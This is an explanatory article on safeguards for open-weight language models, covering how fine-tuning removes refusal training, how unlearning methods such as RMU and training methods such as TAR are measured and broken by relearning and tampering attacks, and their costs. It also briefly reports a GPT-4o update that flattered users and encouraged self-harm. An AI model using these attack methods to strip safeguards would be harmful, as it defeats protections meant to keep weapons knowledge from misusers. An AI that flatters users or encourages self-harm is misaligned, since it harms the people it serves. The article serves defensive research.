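# Tamper-resistant safeguards and the unlearning of hazardous knowledge in open-weight AI models

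## Why safety training does not survive the release of a model's weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Language models of this kind include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually build in some protection against misuse, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove it by training the model further. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive such attempts. Researchers have pursued three main approaches: unlearning, which suppresses hazardous knowledge in a finished model (RMU is a common method); training a model against simulated attacks, as the TAR method does; and pretraining data filtering, which keeps hazardous documents out of the training data.

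A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, on a vast and varied body of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Hospitals and software firms use it to adapt open models to their own work. Refusal training is itself largely fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that more fine-tuning can reverse it, but researchers were surprised by how little was needed.

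### What stays behind when a model is downloaded

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can use safeguards besides the model's refusals. One filter can screen each request before the model answers, and another can screen the answer. The company can also watch for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible.

None of this constrains someone who runs the model on their own computer. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable them. The developer also has no account to ban and cannot see the conversations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, which makes harm harder to remedy as well as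 to prevent.

The developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then returned to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not withdraw the copies already made. Any protection that remains after release must be in the weights themselves, and for most models that has meant refusal training.

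### How cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the founding result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through a paid service. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share that received a 5, the worst grade.

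Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which amounted to five updates of its weights, and to 80.3% with fifty examples. The test instructions did not overlap with the fine-tuning examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, not merely memorised the fine-tuning answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training at the time made only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

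The same study found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the user means no harm. Fine-tuning on a widely used, harmless set of instructions raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning may erase part of the earlier safety training, or training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse harmful requests; the experiments do not show which. Either way, someone who adapts a model for a school can weaken its safeguards without noticing, and then pass the weakened model on to others.

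Later models have the same weakness as these two. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) removed the safeguards from Llama-3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When asked openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, the original models typically complied less than 5% of the time. The altered models complied up to 95% of the time, and one of the attacks needed only 51 examples. *TamperBench*, a 2026 project led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks. A tampering attack is any change to a released model's weights or internal activity that is meant to undo a safeguard. The researchers could tamper with all 21 models, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Some of the models had added defences,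 and *TamperBench* (2026) describes current defences of this type as "largely unsuccessful" under systematic testing.

### Defender, attacker and budget

To say whether a safeguard works, one needs a definition of the contest. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR, describe one in two moves. The defender applies a safeguard G to a model and releases the resulting weights, written θ_G. The attacker has unrestricted access to those weights and limited computing power, and turns them into altered weights θ′_G. Two measurements then decide the matter:

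- safety after the attack, measured on θ′_G;
- usefulness before the attack, measured on θ_G.

A safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. A separate score for usefulness is needed because a defender could overwrite the weights with random noise, which would prevent attackers from getting anything dangerous out of the model but also make it useless to everyone else.

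When a safeguard is meant to remove knowledge, safety is the model's error rate on the forget set, the material it should lose. Usefulness is its accuracy on the retain set, the material on which its performance should not change. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out jailbreaks, which are prompts used to trick an unaltered model into answering.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that an attacker has not succeeded if the model produces harmful text but has lost its fluency or general competence. A defence can therefore succeed either by preventing the harmful behaviour from returning or by making the model unusable when someone tries to restore that behaviour.

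Any claim that a safeguard is tamper-resistant has to include the attacker's budget, because every safeguard fails with enough further training. In the extreme case, the attacker trains a new model from scratch, which no property of the released weights can prevent. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost, and give 500 steps of fine-tuning (updates of the weights) as an example of a reasonable limit. Casper and colleagues write that practical methods "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous".

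Papers measure the size of an attack in steps, examples, tokens of text or computing power, and these do not convert easily into the money and effort an attacker would spend. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also think it is unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would deter many attackers.

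Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it, after which ordinary users can download the altered version. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards already exist. This seems a good reason to test safeguards against fairly well-funded attackers, even if most would-be misusers have little money or skill.

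### Measuring hazardous knowledge

Most research on removing knowledge relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The version now in common use has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, gives the breakdown as 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

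The test is a proxy because a public test of how to build a weapon would itself help people build weapons. Li and colleagues instead asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, and they removed sensitive and export-controlled information. This approach relies on the assumption that a model that has lost the surrounding expert knowledge will also have lost most of the hazardous core. That is plausible, but the public questions cannot confirm it directly.

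A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, whereas a model that does well may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Picking the right answer out of four is also different from noticing why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Nor does the score measure whether a model is willing to help. WMDP questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and a tester can bypass refusals by checking which of the four answer letters the model rates most probable.

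To compare safeguards one also needs to know how much of their effect an attack reverses. The recovered share expresses this:

recovered share = (score after attack − score before attack) ÷ (score of unprotected model − score before attack)

Suppose an unprotected model scores 65% on the biology questions. A safeguard lowers the score to 30%, and an attack then raises it to 58%. The safeguard removed 35 points and the attack restored 28 of them, so the recovered share is 28 ÷ 35, or 80%. This share needs to be reported with the raw scores, because it would also be 80% if a weak safeguard lowered the score only to 60% and an attack raised it to 64%. The share can exceed 100% if the attacker's training adds knowledge that the unprotected model lacked.

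The recovered share hardly applies to refusal training, which leaves almost all of a model's hazardous knowledge in place. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama-3 models scored from about 55% (the smallest model) to about 85% (the largest) on the biology questions, and that removing the safeguards made no significant difference to the scores. They roughly estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its WMDP accuracy by the rate at which it complied with dangerous requests. They call the difference in this estimate before and after removal the safety gap. As released, most of the models scored below 0.05 on this estimate, whatever their size. With safeguards removed, the score rose with size, so larger models had a wider gap, both in Llama-3 and in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

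This estimate is crude. A model that knew nothing but always complied would still get about 0.25, because guessing alone scores 25%. The pattern also comes from only two model families. Still, it suggests that developers who test only the version they release may judge a larger model no more dangerous than a smaller one, even though an attacker could get considerably more from it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

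When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, its researchers assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards. They removed the safeguards themselves and measured what the model could then do, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They considered an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model of this level from scratch. That budget is at least five million times the twenty cents spent in 2023.

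The first stage confirmed the older results: further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. The team then trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared it with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

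Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though on several tests its lead was slight or within the noise. It remained well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

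In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a longer chain of actions, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to weak general skills, such as managing time and tools, which specialist training did not fix.

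OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because they did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. They also acknowledge that their absolute estimate may be too low, because the training data were limited, the software around the model was simple, and a real attacker might find better methods. They warn that a series of releases, each only marginally riskier than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release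 looking alarming. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models, and a score below o3 in 2025 is little reassurance about an open-weight model released in late 2026.

Few developers had followed the example when Casper and colleagues reviewed the ten organisations whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They read the documentation of each organisation's most popular 2025 release, as of October of that year. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test. The other nine, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, did not mention one, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper-resistance. Some may have done such work without reporting it, and the number reporting it may well have risen during 2026.

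Expectations for testing open-weight models, at least, have risen. The Chinese developer Z.AI was one of the nine, for its model GLM-4.5. In November 2026, Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It cites Z.AI's later GLM-5.3 as an example of caution because vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and the full weights were released only after safety evaluations. It is unclear from the description of that release whether the evaluations included an attempt to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

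## Unlearning: suppressing hazardous knowledge in a trained model

Unlearning targets the hazardous knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model. The developer trains a finished model a little further so that it no longer shows what it learned about a dangerous subject but otherwise behaves as before. Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark together with an unlearning method, and later methods are commonly compared with its final version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose users cannot access the weights. RMU has held up badly against attackers who can.

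### How RMU works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes it to the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. These lists are the model's internal activity, and RMU changes them at one chosen layer.

The developer first needs a forget set and a retain set. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers that were sources for the WMDP questions, and their cybersecurity forget set from passages on GitHub. They did not train on the questions themselves. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. They had also prepared harmless texts on biology and computing, but found that the method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, since related text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

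The developer then keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

- x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set.
- h_new is the chosen layer's activity in the model under training, and h_old is the same layer's activity in the frozen copy.
- u is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and c sets how far along it the activity should go.
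- α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, averaged over the tokens in the text.

The first term pulls the activity on hazardous text towards one arbitrary point, regardless of topic, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term penalises any change in the activity on harmless text. Li and colleagues found it was enough to compute the loss at a single layer and adjust only that layer and the two before it.

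The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, in March 2024, used a forerunner of RMU called CUT. Instead of RMU's random direction, CUT used the difference between the model's activity on a prompt describing a novice and on one describing an expert. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT also worked on the larger Yi-34B, where the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues had withheld 122 biology questions from publication as too sensitive. Scores on these were similar to the public scores both before and after unlearning, which gives some support for treating WMDP as a proxy.

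RMU gives similar results on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) report that it lowered the biology score from 69.8% to 32.9% and the cybersecurity score from 44.2% to 25.9%, while MMLU fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. However, the loss of general knowledge depends a good deal on how RMU is applied. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used different data and settings on the same model in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, and MMLU fell from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity experiment and to 45.5% in the biology one.

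*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking, a method closely related to RMU, chiefly as a defence against jailbreaks. Its loss also has two parts, and the part for harmless text does the same job as in RMU. The part for harmful text penalises any remaining similarity between the new activity and the original until the two lists of numbers point in unrelated directions, whereas RMU pushes the activity towards a fixed target. The training text consists of harmful requests and answers, so the method is meant more to interrupt a harmful answer in progress than to make the model forget a subject.

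### Suppressed or removed?

A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold it in weights that no longer influence its answers. The difference matters mainly when the weights are public, because a little fine-tuning might restore access to suppressed knowledge, whereas an attacker would have to teach the model removed knowledge again from other sources.

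Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge had been removed. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer from a layer's activity. On the CUT models, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts, which succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps. The unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

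That search covered only one question from each subject, though, and neither test changed the weights. The method also gives reason for doubt, because if training adjusts three layers, whatever the other layers stored is still there. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that the changes RMU makes are not interpretable, so a developer cannot inspect the weights to find out whether the knowledge is gone.

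Fine-tuning is a more direct test. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a Llama-3-8B model treated with RMU, which served as a baseline for their own method, TAR. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biology questions and the treated model scored 31.2%. After fine-tuning attacks, the treated model averaged 64.9%. The attacks therefore recovered about 86% of the lost accuracy, or (64.9 − 31.2) ÷ (70.5 − 31.2).

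This weakens the case for RMU as a safeguard, but it does not quite prove that the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model on biology may simply be teaching it biology.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to test whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge still in the weights or teaches it again. They collected facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and tested it only on the rest. Learning the year of a treaty does not help date an unrelated election, so the fine-tuning could not have taught the model the test answers. Any answers that came back must therefore have still been in the weights.

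Most of the facts did come back. On facts learned in pretraining, the fine-tuned models reached 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. This figure is not directly comparable with the recovered share, because it counts the whole score, not only the part that unlearning removed. A model that originally scored 60% on a four-choice test and then lost all the tested knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is 42% of its original accuracy. Still, 88% is far more than guessing can explain. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more robust when researchers plant the facts by fine-tuning before removing them, so such tests may overstate how well a method works.

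Even if the fine-tuning only restored the model's ability to answer questions of this type, the facts were still present in the model, so unlearning had only suppressed them.

Xiao and colleagues used the same design on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. RMU had lowered the cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.7%, and the attack raised it to 54.6%, recovering 90% of the loss. In biology, RMU had lowered the score from 64.0% to 26.7%, and the attack raised it to 49.8%, recovering 62%. The attack made 100 passes over the training facts, and the reported score is the best the model reached during those passes, after some smoothing. The full sets contained only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, which leaves roughly 41 and 29 for the final test. A difference of a few points between methods may therefore be noise, but the rise from 28.7% to 54.6%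 is too large to dismiss as noise.

### When a low score means a broken model

In the broader TRIAGE study of September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou compared 12 unlearning methods on four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Besides testing the models' answers, they measured how sensitive each model's predictions were to its individual weights, before and after unlearning. They did this for hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and general text from Wikipedia. A precise method would change the sensitivities only on hazardous text.

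RMU was the most precise of the methods that had any real effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but it shifted the measure almost as much on harmless text from the hazardous fields (6.04%) as on hazardous text (7.05%). The shift on general text was 0.24%. The RMU model also got only 58 of 100 ordinary computer security questions right, compared with 82 for a model that another method had left almost unchanged. Li and colleagues had seen the same problem with CUT, which preserved scores in college biology but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this weakness to such methods disturbing a model's activity without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge.

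Ataee and Triantafillou then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set for at most 500 updates. The RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.9% to 69.4% on the biology questions, recovering 99% of the accuracy it had lost from the original model's 69.8%. Four other methods had lowered the score to between 26.9% and 64.1% without wrecking the model. After the attack, all four models scored between 68.7% and 69.8%, so the size of the initial drop made almost no difference to the final score.

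It seems very unlikely that the 50 documents taught the RMU model enough to account for its rise of more than 36 points. Three of the 12 methods had hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B, so the models they produced can serve as a control. The same fine-tuning moved those models' biology and cybersecurity scores by less than one point.

Three other methods ruined the model. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 65.7% to between 24% and 27%, about what guessing would achieve. The attack restored at most about one point of the combined biology and cybersecurity score, so a tester who looked only at the WMDP scores would have thought these methods were the best safeguards in the study.

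However, fine-tuning can sometimes partly restore a model that unlearning has ruined. Gradient ascent, one of the three methods, trains the model to make the hazardous text less probable. It cut Zephyr-7B's general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning on the hazardous documents then brought general accuracy back up to 54.5% and raised the average score on the hazardous questions by 16.5 points. Ataee and Triantafillou interpret this as the partial repair of a collapsed model, not the specific restoration of the targeted knowledge. The distinction would hardly matter to an attacker, but it matters to anyone studying unlearning, because the hazardous score rose along with general accuracy and so is not evidence that gradient ascent had singled out the hazardous knowledge.

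RMU also failed in a simpler way on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, where the biology score did not fall (it was 81.5% before unlearning and 83.0% afterwards). Tuning may well be the cause. The study used one group of settings for each method, and it compressed this model to fit it into memory. CUT had worked on a model of about the same size, so size alone is probably not the explanation. Still, developers evidently cannot assume that settings that work on one model will have any effect on another.

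Unlearning has the advantage of needing little compute. Each run took about 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three A100 GPUs, which are data-centre chips from 2020.

### Forgetting in directions that are harder to reverse

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why the knowledge returns so easily. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activity varies most from one piece of text to another. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning mostly restored them, often by more than 90%. The minor components recovered much less.

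They derive an approximate formula for this:

recovery of component k ≈ 1 − exp(−a·σ_k²·T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activity along component k, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and a is a positive constant. A component with a hundredth of another's variance would need a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. The derivation treats the network as linear near its starting point, which is a considerable simplification, but the measured pattern agrees with its prediction for five unlearning methods besides the one first examined.

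Their remedy, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant components from the activity before computing the loss, so that training must act on the minor ones. They combined it with existing methods, including two from a 2025 paper by Sondej and Yang. The first, MLP Breaking, resembles circuit breaking but acts on the blocks within each layer that are thought to store many facts. The second, CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), filters common patterns out of each weight update. They also combined it with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss.

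The table gives the scores that Xiao and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and after the attack, with the recovered share in brackets. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 (90%) | 26.7 → 49.8 (62%) |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8 → 53.9 (87%) | 28.0 → 48.7 (58%) |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 (94%) | 29.9 → 58.8 (85%) |
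| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 (45%) | 22.1 → 29.7 (18%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 (18%) | 22.8 → 26.4 (9%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware minimisation | 26.2 → 28.5 (7%) | 25.9 → 31.4 (14%) |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Minor component unlearning adds very little to RMU alone but gives a useful further gain on top of CIR. Sharpness-aware minimisation did better still in cybersecurity but worse in biology, and there are too few test questions to rank the last two rows reliably. Both are clearly far ahead of RMU and preserve more general knowledge, with MMLU scores staying within a point of the original 65.1%.

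Using minor components also lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack on two other models, from 30.3% to 24.3% on Gemma-2-9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% on Qwen3-8B. The method required modest extra training to reach the same degree of forgetting on Llama-3.1-8B, with 208 steps instead of 96 in cybersecurity and 231 instead of 154 in biology.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the original model, training the unlearned one to imitate its internal activity. Scores reached only 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. This is a stress test, since an attacker with the original model would not need the unlearned one. A more serious gap is that the attacks used at most a few hundred short sentences. By the formula above, minor components should also recover if the attacker trains for long enough. Xiao and colleagues argue that related text would still give too inconsistent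 a signal to restore them, but an attacker with a large library of papers would be a much harder test.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first tested an idealised case. They took a model with the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never had it, until the two gave much the same answers. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, because the imitating model had started from weights that contained it.

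The next step was to train a new model from random initial weights. Lee and colleagues did this through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They used an unlearned model as the teacher. Because the suppressed knowledge did not appear in the teacher's outputs, the student did not learn it and was much harder to retrain on it.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, which damages the weights without erasing them, and then repairs the copy through distillation. More noise makes the unlearning more robust but requires more repair. In experiments on language and arithmetic with small models, UNDO at its strongest setting was as robust as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed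 60–80% as much computing power, and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but the match with perfect filtering comes from the small, artificial tasks.

For a large model, 60% of the compute used in pretraining is far more than a quarter of an hour on three GPUs, and needing that much gives up much of what made unlearning attractive. But a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one for release, as many do, has to run the distillation anyway, and unlearning the teacher first would add little compute.

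## Training a model to withstand fine-tuning

RMU training does not test how the model would respond to later fine-tuning. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly attacked copies of a model during training by fine-tuning them, and adjusted the original so that the next attack would achieve less. Their first results were far better than RMU's, but other researchers then broke the safeguard with small changes to the same attacks.

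### The TAR training loop

The method starts with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, a method similar to RMU that pushes the model's activations towards a different random direction for each token. On its own, this lowered Llama-3-8B's biology score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back up to 61.6% on average.

The second stage repeats the following round 750 times:

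1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how safe the attacked copy is, using hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Work out what change would make the attacked copy safer, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. In the same update, penalise any loss of ability on harmless text.

The third step uses a shortcut, because calculating how each original weight affects the copy after dozens of updates would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so any change to the original carries over unaltered to the copy. It also measures the copy at several points during the 64 steps, so one simulated attack stands in for many attacks of different lengths.

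The training as a whole looks for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the types of attack in the training.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked copy is safe, and D_TR is the hazardous text used to measure it.
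- L_retain is the loss on harmless text, D_retain. It rises if the model gets worse at predicting that text or if its internal activity drifts from that of a reference copy.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried setting L_TR to the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, so that the defender gains whenever the attacker does badly. However, maximising the attacker's loss can make training diverge. The model also learned to make that loss very high for only the first few steps of an attack. The loss then fell and stayed low, so an attacker who kept training would have succeeded.

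They rewarded high entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is highest when the model treats every token as equally likely. An attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text wants the model to become confident about the right next token, so the attack has achieved nothing if the copy stays completely uncertain. With this reward, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish. In one longer test attack, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps.

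### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models in 26 ways in biology and 24 ways in each of the other two subjects. These attacks lasted 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table gives the percentage scores from their revised paper.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Retained subjects, unprotected → TAR |
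|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In biology, the attacks recovered about 17% of the lost accuracy, or (35.2 − 28.1) ÷ (70.5 − 28.1), compared with about 86% for RMU. The training also lowered accuracy on the subjects that the model was supposed to retain by an average of 10.6 points. A developer can choose a milder version. In the biology experiment, setting λ_TR to a quarter of its final value gave 62.5% accuracy on the retained subjects and a biology score of 39.9% after the attacks.

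Two details suggest that the loop makes a model fragile more than it removes its knowledge. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the first safeguard, attacks meant to restore hazardous knowledge lowered the model's biology score from 47.3% to 35.5%. And where TAR held, the attacked models also did badly on the retained subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably consider this the attacker's problem, but an innocent user whose data resembled the forget set could ruin a model in the same way. Fine-tuning on economics texts did not cause this damage. It raised the economics score of the biology-safeguarded model from 59.7% to 64.7%, and the biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

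The protection also depended on anticipating the attack. An earlier version of TAR did badly against one type of attack, which brought the biology score to 58.7%. Adding a short version of that attack to the training loop cut the score to 29.7%. It is encouraging that a developer can fix a weakness like this, but an attacker can then look for one that the developer missed.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model. Before any tampering, the TAR model complied with 31.4% and the ordinary model with 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

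### Repeating the attacks

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published a re-examination, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. (Xiangyu Qi, its first author, had also led the 2023 study of how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals.) Using the published biology model, they reran three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long, five times with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples.

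The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts at each attack exceeded 60%. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but results vary a great deal from run to run. An attacker can repeat a run cheaply and keep the best copy, so the best attempt matters more than the average.

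Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a bug in the data loader. It had ignored the random seeds they set, so their test attacks reused example orderings from TAR training. With the bug fixed, the resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. The revised paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands.

A later test casts doubt even on that claim. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the fine-tuning steps needed to raise the biology scores of various protected models above 60%. The gentlest of five attacks on TAR had not reached that score after 510 steps, but the other four needed only 66 to 126 steps on average. The same four attacks needed 23 to 40 steps against RMU and 10 to 30 against an unprotected model. TAR therefore slowed the attacks, but a model trained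 on filtered data lasted longer in the two attacks reported for it.

Qi and colleagues also found far more damage to ordinary abilities than the original tests showed. The TAR model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% in grade-school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% in a programming test. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, perhaps because a multiple-choice test does not require the model to write anything coherent. When asked 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", the model often gave garbled answers. It had also become more willing to answer harmful requests in general, and its compliance with one set of them rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

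The garbling was partly a side effect of fixing another fault. The supposedly harmless retain set used for the first published model contained a good deal of biology. That model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions in the standard format but over 45% when the testers put the same questions in chat format, so it clearly still had much of the knowledge. Cleaning the data closed this gap, but the new model answered harmless biology questions much less fluently than the old one.

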